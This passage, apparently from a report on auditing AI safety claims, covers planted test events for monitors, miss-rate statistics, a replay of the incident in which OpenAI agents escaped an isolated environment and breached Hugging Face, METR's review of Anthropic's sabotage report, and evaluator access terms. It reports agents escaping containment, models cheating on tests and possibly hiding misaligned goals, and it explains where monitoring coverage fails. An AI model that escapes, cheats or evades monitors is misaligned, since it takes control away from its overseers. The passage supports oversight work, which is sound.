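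South and colleagues suggest giving users the model's answer immediately and producing proofs only when someone asks for them. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its answers, users who demanded proofs for 59 randomly chosen answers would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the practice networks are unrealistic, proving the score does not make them a better test.

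### Planted test events

An authentic log can still come from a monitor that missed half the traffic. To check the whole monitoring pipeline, engineers can plant harmless test events where agents operate and count how many reach the end of it. For example, a script in an agent's container might try to contact 300 forbidden addresses, each with its own serial number. The assessor then looks for every number in the network log, the monitor's alerts and the on-call engineer's queue. If number 57 appears in the network log but not among the alerts, the fault lies between those two points. A recall trial on stored transcripts would not find this fault, because it starts with text that has already reached the monitor.

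If the system misses a share m of such events, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it catches all 300 is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate m is 0.01, the probability of finding no misses in 300 events is 0.049. An assessor who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

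The calculation fails if the events are not independent. Suppose the script sends them in ten bursts of 30, and each burst arrives or is lost as a whole, depending on whether one server is running. The assessor has only ten independent observations, and the miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Spreading the events evenly over 30 days would mean one every 2.4 hours, so any longer outage would affect at least one. Irregular timing makes the events harder to anticipate, but it can leave longer gaps in which an outage goes unnoticed.

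The result also applies only to events of the same kind as those planted. Catching 300 forbidden connections doesn't show whether the monitor would notice a deleted file or an agent that disguised its traffic. Whoever plants the events should keep the list from the monitoring team until the count is complete, then mark the events as planted so that nobody includes them in incident statistics.

Assessors need to know a monitor's intended coverage before they interpret how many planted events produced alerts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) puts Anthropic's monitoring coverage of its coding tool, Claude Code, at 10 per cent. If that monitor picked sessions at random, about 270 of 300 planted events would produce no alert even if everything worked. METR recommended that Anthropic raise the coverage to nearly 100 per cent and attack its own monitoring and code review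 to look for weaknesses. Planting events would be one way to start.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

Developers can also use preserved records to test a new monitor on an old incident. OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, according to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they could access external services. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the original evaluation, so the replay does not show whether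 the new monitors are better than the old ones.

The quality of a replay depends on the surviving records. If the times are as uncertain as those METR reconstructed, a one-hour error would matter little for a lead of 30 hours but could make a lead of "30 minutes" meaningless. OpenAI may have had more accurate times from other logs, so an assessor should ask which logs it used. A replay also cannot show how a monitor would have reacted to activity that container resets erased.

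Activation probes are especially hard to replay because an ordinary transcript does not contain the model's internal activity, so the developer has to run the text through the same model again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a model that existed only inside the company, so outsiders could not repeat this step without OpenAI's help.

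Replaying a known incident is also an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when its engineers knew what the monitors should have caught. Even if nobody tuned the monitors to this case, one success in one attempt is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5 per cent. The replay also does not measure false alarms, which OpenAI could count by replaying harmless runs from the same week.

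A replay also doesn't test how people would respond to an alert. Staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, so an earlier warning in July would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it.

OpenAI's September incident, in which the monitors caught an agent's escape within 15 minutes, is better evidence in one respect because nobody knew the case beforehand. But companies are more likely to learn of live incidents that their monitors catch than of those the monitors miss, so a list of successes does not give a detection rate. An outsider could make a replay harder by choosing incidents that the monitoring engineers had never seen and mixing them with harmless runs. METR recommended a similar precaution for Anthropic's alignment tests, setting aside some techniques that nobody may use for tuning.

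### Cross-checking and repeating tests

Comparing transcripts with independent network logs can reveal false or missing entries that hashes cannot detect. Suppose the 200 transcripts in the earlier example contain commands for 4,000 connections, and the network log contains 4,012. The extra 12 might be automatic software updates, activity missing from a transcript, or something an agent concealed. The assessor should also look for connections that appear only in the transcripts, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals. A command with no matching connection may have failed, or the agent may have invented its result.

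This check works best if the other log comes from a different organisation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator with access to both companies could check how many of these actions appear in OpenAI's transcripts. Network logs are also incomplete. They don't show what an agent did to files on its own machine, and encryption may hide a message's content even when the log records its destination.

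An assessor can also repeat part of a test. For example, if the developer reports a 3 per cent success rate, the assessor might repeat 50 of the runs, having decided beforehand to investigate if the agent succeeds in four or more. If the true rate is 3 per cent, four or more successes will occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the assessor will miss the discrepancy about a quarter of the time. An assessor can therefore use a small repetition to detect a badly wrong figure, but can hardly distinguish 3 per cent from 4 this way.

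An assessor who repeats the test on the developer's harness will also repeat any errors caused by the harness's bugs. A second harness might avoid those bugs, but a different score could then be due to the new harness. The assessor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help to identify it.

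### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's report

In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two older models. For the new review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and the full report, including five passages it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR lists no raw transcripts or monitor logs among the non-public evidence it received.

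METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR suspected the model could recognise many of the tests as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would be weak evidence. It said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

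Anthropic's answers to some of METR's questions revealed facts about the records that were not in the public report. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments. Staff had then done a basic manual check of those, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method of one sabotage experiment. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they made METR somewhat more suspicious of the other experiments.

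METR needed better records elsewhere. Anthropic relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had initially said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, but could not tell without a more detailed description of the process. Keeping the original answers and the follow-up messages would have let METR judge whether it had.

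METR's own records had a similar weakness. METR found cheating in 19 runs by Opus 4.6 and five by its predecessor, but it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models, so the increase is only suggestive.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and promised an update if later changes to the public report materially affected its opinion. A safety case that cites an outside review should state which version the reviewers read.

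### The access OpenAI granted in November

Reviewing a finished report helps little if the model may have learned to evade the monitors the report relies on. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a future model with far fewer signs of misconduct might only have become better at hiding it. According to METR, traditional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because assessors need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

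OpenAI's agreements of November 16 go some way towards providing such access. They cover four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether OpenAI's systems can recognise it |
| Transluce | Whether alignment tests after training are sufficient, and in 2027 how OpenAI uses them in release decisions |
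| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

OpenAI's terms with METR and Goodfire differ. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that METR may decide what to investigate in its first assessment, and that the scope of its second was still under discussion. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish them.

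Apollo has the most detailed published terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will have access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. One claim they will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To test it, they need to know which internal activity the monitors examined, because a search limited to flagged behaviour would miss any subversion the monitors did not flag.

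OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation here is a statement by the company, without the hardware evidence described earlier. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

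These terms give Apollo less access than METR considers necessary to fully investigate a serious incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the original environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Apollo will get some of this access, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

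### Independence, funding and redaction

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not have the final say over what its assessors examine. It points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed in September to "employee-like access", and that the agreements fall short of this. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. thezvi also considers the pledge unfulfilled, but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

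Assessors have practical reasons to accept restricted terms. Without an agreement, they would see almost none of the internal records, and even with limited access they can uncover facts such as Anthropic's failed scans. But readers may mistake a narrow examination for a broad one. Apollo's commitment to list the questions it could not assess reduces that risk if people who cite its reports repeat the list.

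Money can also affect independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges having an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it uses their models for free and works with unreleased ones. For an embedded evaluation with employee-like access, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Accenture may therefore see more of the records than Apollo does at OpenAI, but also have a stronger financial reason to please the company it examines.

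Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. For high-assurance audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. That would remove a direct conflict of interest, but an auditor that depends on the company for access would still have a reason to avoid offending it.

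Companies also control the timetable. The nonprofit SecureBio disclosed that it had four working days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, one fewer than agreed. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 working days or more. With four days, an assessor can run a few tests but has little time to trace the developer's figures back to the transcripts.

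Some redactions take little away from readers. METR read all five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and concluded that publishing them would have had some downside for the company without significantly improving public understanding. METR could judge this only because Anthropic let it see the passages. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes stricter terms for METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

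| Examination in 2026 | What the outsiders could examine | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk report | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers | Could redact or veto the review. METR could say that redactions had occurred |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents, some technical staff | Could redact the public summary. The reviewers could not disclose this independently |
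| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, some staff | Could redact non-public information. The investigators could say whether it mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and monitoring systems, selected staff | Can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Readers of the monitoring review's summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything. The reviewers also did not verify OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the faults they found in its production safeguards. A safety case that relies on those fixes therefore needs a new test of the repaired system.

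Anthropic's right to veto METR's review was another problem, because a company could in principle allow favourable reviews and block the rest. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, outsiders could have asked why. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them.

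### Assurance levels

Outside examinations vary widely, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The proposal comes from AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that could benefit from more demand for audits.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Problems an audit can detect | Problems it can miss |
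|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities found by standard tests, glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment, differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
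| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's own statements. At AAL-2, they examine samples of training and test logs, check most or all parts of the safety case, and repeat some of the company's evaluations. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and cryptographic evidence of where logs came from. AAL-4 requires tamper-evident logs throughout the company, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, and teams that try to defeat the verification tools.

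METR spent about a month reviewing Anthropic's report and relied partly on the company's answers, so its review fits AAL-1 best. Apollo's four months and access to training records are closer to AAL-2, but OpenAI's control over interviews and evidence limits what Apollo can check. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. A developer could already adopt AAL-4's simpler techniques, such as giving an assessor the root of a Merkle tree of its 200 transcripts on the day of the test.

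Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they remain valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, much as evidence lapses in Srivastava's register.
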